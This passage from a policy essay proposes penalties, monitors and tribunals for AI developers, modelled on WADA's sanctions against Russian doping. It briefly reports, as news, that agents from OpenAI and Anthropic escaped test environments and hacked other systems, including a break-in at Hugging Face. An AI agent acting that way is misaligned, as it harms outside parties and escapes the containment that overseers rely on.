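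The example treats a company as one person, but the manager who skips the safeguard may get a bonus for the early release while shareholders pay the fine. Since an athlete's ban falls on the athlete, some penalties for AI developers should likewise fall on the people responsible, such as the loss of a bonus or a multi-year ban on approving releases.

### What anyone can do to a developer now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents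 had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The Commission may face the same difficulty WADA did before 2018. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The companies' lawyers will surely also point out that OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The date may not matter, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models already applied by then.

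American state laws set much smaller penalties. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount the developer in the example takes in every 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These laws may still be useful because a lawsuit can expose documents and embarrass the company, but the penalties won't change when it releases a model. The White House Accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for breaking it.

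Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that all three would leave stronger state laws in place. The details differ a good deal:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have few fixed rules to break.
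- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Prior approval has an advantage over fines because a developer cannot profit from a model it isn't allowed to sell. The regulator doesn't have to catch the developer afterwards or guess how large a fine would deter it. But approval doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and some of the worst incidents so far began with such models. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and liability rule would cover those better, so the two proposals would work well together.

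#### What a monitor can do without the law

A private monitor can publish what it found or stop working with the developer. Publication is quick and can influence customers, investors and regulators. It works best when the finding is specific, for example that the developer left a named test out of its report. Its effect will probably fade if every report contains a dozen criticisms and no customer ever leaves.

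Threatening to withdraw gives a monitor limited leverage over a developer that has no duty to have one. The developer could carry on unmonitored, and the public would lose its only outside observer. Withdrawal would hurt the developer much more if the law required every developer to have an approved monitor before a release, because it would then have to delay its launch until it found a replacement.

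WADA can suspend a laboratory's accreditation, as it did in Moscow in 2015, and other laboratories then have to analyse the samples. An AI monitor could use a similar intermediate sanction. It could accredit a developer's own testing team and suspend the accreditation if it found that the team had misreported results. Outside evaluators would then have to repeat the team's tests, at the developer's expense, before the next release. Customers could keep using existing models in the meantime.

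### A developer that its government needs

The American government can stop an American developer, as it showed with Anthropic's Fable 5, but it can also choose not to. If the president believed that a developer was essential to staying ahead of China, a domestic regulator probably wouldn't keep the developer's model off the market for long.

The European Union could still close its own market. The developer would lose money but could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere. European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors had, and Washington might respond with tariffs. The Commission would need to be willing to accept these consequences, and developers will judge its threats by whether they think it is.

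Sport worked around a similar obstacle by acting through the organisations that control access to events. In AI, the equivalents would be chip suppliers, cloud providers, app stores and large customers. They could promise to stop doing business with a developer if a tribunal found a serious breach. But some of them, such as Google, develop frontier models themselves or own shares in companies that do.

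A joint refusal might also break competition law. The Russian side made a similar argument at CAS, and the panel rejected it partly because it doubted that WADA was an association of businesses. A group of cloud providers would not have that defence, so governments would have to require the refusal by law.

A better option is for several governments to agree in advance that each will apply the same tribunal's findings in its own market. A developer might give up sales in one country, but probably not in the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada together. Each government would also be less exposed to American retaliation than if it acted alone. But the agreement could not stop a government from using the model for its own purposes, for instance in its armed forces. Sport has no remedy for this either, since WADA has struggled even to make the United States pay its dues.

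### How severe, and who decides

A severe penalty does little if nobody will impose it. The IOC declined to exclude the whole Russian team from Rio in 2016, and CAS later cut WADA's four-year sanctions on Russia to two years. Smaller penalties meet less resistance. In 2018, the testing programmes of Nigeria and North Korea did not comply with the Code. WADA barred the two countries from hosting events, restricted their funding and took away their right to hold certain offices, but let their athletes compete normally.

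For AI developers, a graded system could begin with a private notice and a deadline, followed by a published finding. The monitor could then suspend the developer's testing team, and the regulator could delay its next release and finally restrict sales. Each step should follow automatically if the developer misses the deadline, because a regulator that has to make a new political decision every time will be tempted to stop. However, a developer could profit from a serious breach while the sanctions escalated. WADA avoids this with a fast track for "critical" breaches, and sanctions for falsifying a safety log or hiding a model from the monitor should likewise start near the top of the scale.

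#### Strict liability or fault

CAS combined strict liability with an assessment of fault. It held RUSADA in breach whether or not RUSADA could have prevented the tampering, but considered RUSADA's own conduct when deciding on the fine. The panel found no bad faith, but it counted RUSADA's persistent denials and its failure to hire an expert to review WADA's evidence against the agency. It also limited the conditions for reinstatement to things within RUSADA's control, whereas WADA had wanted reinstatement to depend partly on how the Russian government behaved.

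The same division would suit AI developers. A missing log would bring a small penalty if a supplier's equipment had failed and the developer reported it promptly, and a much larger one if managers denied the problem without investigating it. A developer can also write its own requirements into its suppliers' contracts, whereas RUSADA could not give orders to the police agency that held the data.

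A rule that penalized only proven fault would be gentler on honest mistakes, but it would reward a company for keeping poor records of who decided what. It is better suited to penalties against individuals, who should not lose their careers over something they could not have known about.

#### A separate tribunal

A monitor that also punishes can act quickly and knows the subject well. The European Commission works roughly this way. It investigates, decides and fines, and companies can then go to court. But this would work poorly for evaluators inside a developer, because engineers will say less to somebody who can fine their employer. A monitor that has announced an investigation may also find it hard to admit that it was wrong.

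The RUSADA case is a good argument for a separate tribunal. WADA believed its penalties were proportionate, but a CAS panel with no stake in WADA's reputation disagreed. RUSADA still disputed the findings but found the result acceptable enough to drop the matter. CAS is an imperfect model because the panel's president came from a special list of arbitrators, and CAS does not disclose how it compiles that list. An AI tribunal should publish its selection rules and exclude anyone with a recent financial tie to a developer or to the monitor.

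The main drawback is delay. WADA copied the Moscow data in January 2019, and the ruling came 23 months later, after the parties had filed more than 48,000 pages. That would be far too slow for AI. Sport partly addresses this with provisional suspensions, which keep some athletes out of competition until a panel hears their case. A regulator could likewise hold back a model within days if the monitor showed good reason to think it dangerous, and the tribunal could then have 60 days to confirm or lift the hold. Any fine could wait for the full hearing.
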